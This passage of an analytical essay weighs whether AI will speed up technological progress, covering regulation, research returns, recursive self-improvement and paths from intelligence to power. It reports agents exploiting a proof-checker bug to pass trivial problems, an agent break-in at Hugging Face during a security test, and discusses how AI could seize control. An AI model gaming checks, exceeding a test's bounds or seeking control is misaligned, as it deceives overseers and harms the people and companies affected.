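In some of Teslo's examples, people already have the knowledge they need. Doctors saved an infant, baby KJ, with a gene-editing treatment made for him alone. The scientists know how to do the same for other children, but manufacturing costs, which are partly due to regulation, make it hard. She compares this with housing, which has become more expensive than ever although people have known how to build better homes for decades. She thinks faster trials would do more for medicine than cleverer laboratory work, and she treats China as a natural experiment.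 Chinese companies now account for more than half of large Western drug firms' licensing deals, up from none ten years ago. The increase is suggestive, but much else changed in China over the same years.

When Teslo made this case at a dinner, someone from an AI company replied that AI would soon be persuasive enough to remove such obstacles. AI has out-argued elite debaters in writing, but changing a law is harder than winning over one stranger. It takes the agreement of many people who must answer for the result, and it has organised opponents, who could use persuasive AI too.

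People can change rules, unlike the speed at which a cell divides. If AI produced many promising treatments, voters and patients might demand faster trials, but they might also demand stricter ones after the first serious accident.

### Harder research and more researchers

Even without regulation, progress tends to require more research effort over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

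Genewein and colleagues reply that an AI company could multiply its artificial researchers by 18 far more easily than a country can train people. They estimate that chip performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold each year, spending on chips 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these increase usable computing power about tenfold a year, so an 18-fold increase takes little more than a year. However, they accept that their reply covers only the thinking part of research, and better chips also required new factories and many experiments.

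MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar argument for technology as a whole. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total mental work AI can do is growing hundreds of times faster than the human total. Once the two are about equal, nearly all further growth will come from AI. They conclude that AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect more progress in mathematics and computational biology than in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

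How far diminishing returns would prevent this acceleration depends on their form. Suppose the pace of discovery rises only with the fourth root of research effort, so that 16 times the effort doubles the pace. Making discovery ten times faster would then require 10,000 times the effort. Reaching that level would take four years if effort grew tenfold a year along with computing power, or about six if spending on chips stopped growing. Even steep diminishing returns would therefore only delay the acceleration. But no amount of extra effort can overcome a fixed limit, such as the seven years a seven-year trial needs to produce its result.

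A tenfold pace of technological progress would be transformative even if it never rose further. Research would speed up, but people and parliaments wouldn't make decisions any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

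AI might have large effects just by getting cheaper, even if it didn't become more capable. If the cost of running a given system fell by a factor of four each year, which Genewein and colleagues consider a conservative estimate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost less than a thousand dollars in ten years.

### Whether AI can keep accelerating its own progress

Growth in computing power relies on investors and power stations, whereas Good's intelligence explosion would have to continue because AI kept improving AI, even if nobody added more people or chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out under what conditions that would happen. They show that even full automation might not lead to an explosion, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find. Chalmers raised the same possibility, and they express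 it in quantities that researchers can try to measure.

They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The feedback has three steps:

1. A more capable AI increases the effective amount of research. Call the increase *x* per cent for each extra point on the index.
2. More research makes algorithms more efficient. From past growth rates, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 1 per cent more research eventually makes them about 1 per cent more efficient.
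3. More efficient algorithms raise the score. A gain of 1 per cent adds about 0.065 points.

One extra point therefore leads to a further 0.065*x* points. If 0.065*x* is more than 1, which requires *x* to be at least 15, each gain produces a larger one and progress accelerates without outside help.

To estimate *x*, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, while the early tools had no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

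That margin depends on the second step, which is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. If research effort grew threefold a year in both cases, the higher figure would make research about 2.1 times as productive as they assume (ln 10/ln 3), and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the reported 9 per cent. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, *x* is about 4, which is below the threshold with either efficiency estimate. So the present evidence isn't enough to tell whether the feedback sustains itself, although they think it is getting stronger.

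Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration either. If AI improves only one of two processes that training needs, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost, as experiments do in the formula for bottlenecks. Some improvements also have a ceiling, since software that already gets half of a chip's possible performance can at most double it. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting short acceleration a "growth spurt". They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow fields with quick and cheap checks, such as programming and mathematics, than in everything at once. An index of AI ability could then rise quickly while medicine and construction changed slowly.

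Genewein and colleagues ask what else might slow AI's progress from the level of an ordinary person to superintelligence, which they define roughly as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They also suggest what might reduce each obstacle.

| Obstacle | What might reduce it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, practice and data that AI produces |
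| Money, chips or energy run short | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Today's neural networks prove inadequate | New designs, which AI could help to find |
| Research gets harder | AI that needs fewer experiments |
| AI can't form concepts that humans lack | Large groups of AIs, or learning directly from the world |
| Nobody can measure superhuman ability | AI that helps to build and run the tests |
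| Governments or the public slow AI down | Economic and military competition |

They don't claim to know which of these will matter. The measurement problem directly affects self-improvement, because a system can't reliably improve itself if it can't tell an improvement from a mistake. Even mathematics is easy to check only while the checker works. They describe an experiment in which agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they couldn't stop the others.

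The conceptual obstacle is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. But no human of that time could have done it in one step either. People got there through centuries of smaller steps and new observations, and an AI that could make those steps faster wouldn't need to skip them.

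### From intelligence to power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Like Levy, they attribute growth in power to better knowledge and tools rather than better brains. They expect people to use AI as another such tool, and would rather limit the power given to AI systems than the systems' intelligence.

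The distinction between intelligence and power is sound, and Premise 2 of the basic argument often obscures it. But intelligence is also a means of getting power, and people may not keep to the limits they set on AI. A company whose AI must wait for a person to approve every step will work more slowly than a rival whose AI needn't wait. Genewein and colleagues expect this pressure to make systems more autonomous, because human feedback is slow and expensive.

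*Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on Henrich's work, gives a different reason to doubt that a clever machine could seize control. Nobody has ever taken over the world, so no machine can learn how from past examples. It would have to learn by trying, and its first attempts would almost certainly fail in ways that people noticed. It couldn't rehearse in a perfect simulation, as a program that practises Go against itself can. *Limits to Learning* also argues that thinking gives diminishing returns when data is scarce, and asks whether the reader would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to the next fifty years of research papers.

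This is Kelly's complaint about "thinkism" applied to conquest, and it counts against the idea that a machine could win at the first attempt by pure reasoning. It is weaker if the machine can practise the separate skills it needs. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima worked without a full test because physicists had tested its components and understood how they would behave together. An AI trying to take control of a country for the first time would already have experience of persuading people, earning money and breaking into computers. Failed attempts at these needn't alarm anyone, since companies receive fraudulent emails every day.

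A visible attempt also doesn't always bring a quick response. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The break-in was far less than a takeover of the world, and people noticed it within days, as the essay would predict, but by then it had succeeded.

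### Many copies and modest advantages

*Limits to Learning* holds that a single intelligence can't threaten humanity but that a group could. If companies let many AI agents run part of the economy, the agents could develop a culture of their own that people don't understand. The longer people relied on the agents, the harder it would be to manage without them, and the agents would have a very strong bargaining position. This could happen without any one agent being exceptionally intelligent or attacking anyone.

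Amodei makes the same point on a larger scale. He imagines a "country of geniuses" appearing around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who are each far more capable than any Nobel prize winner or statesman. The theory of cultural evolution gives no reason to dismiss such a population, since it holds that large, well-connected groups make a species powerful. Unlike a real country, though, this one would have no land, factories or soldiers of its own, and would occupy data centres that other people own, supply with electricity and can switch off. How well its members worked together would also matter, since groups of agents don't always outperform single ones.

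An advantage also doesn't have to be unlimited to be enough. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he had captured the Aztec capital. His steel and guns gave him a limited advantage, but he also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the city's population. So a modest lead in technology can help overthrow a much larger power, but it may need luck and willing partners.

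A small lead can also become a large one. Suppose two companies' AI systems both improve tenfold a year by some measure, and one company is six months ahead. Its systems are always about 3.2 times as good as its rival's. If progress speeds up to a hundredfold a year, the same six months makes them ten times as good. Cunningham and colleagues warn that companies or states with slightly better skills could gain much more power than others this way. This can happen only while the leader keeps its methods secret and the rival can't buy or copy them. So far, rivals have often caught up within months.

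Who holds the advantage matters as much as its size, because a government or large company already has people who carry out its orders and could gain control with a much smaller lead than a machine acting alone would need. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore list takeover by the people who control a superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI. They propose spreading data centres and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. That would make it harder for one holder to use a large advantage unopposed, but it would do little against machines in different countries that cooperated.
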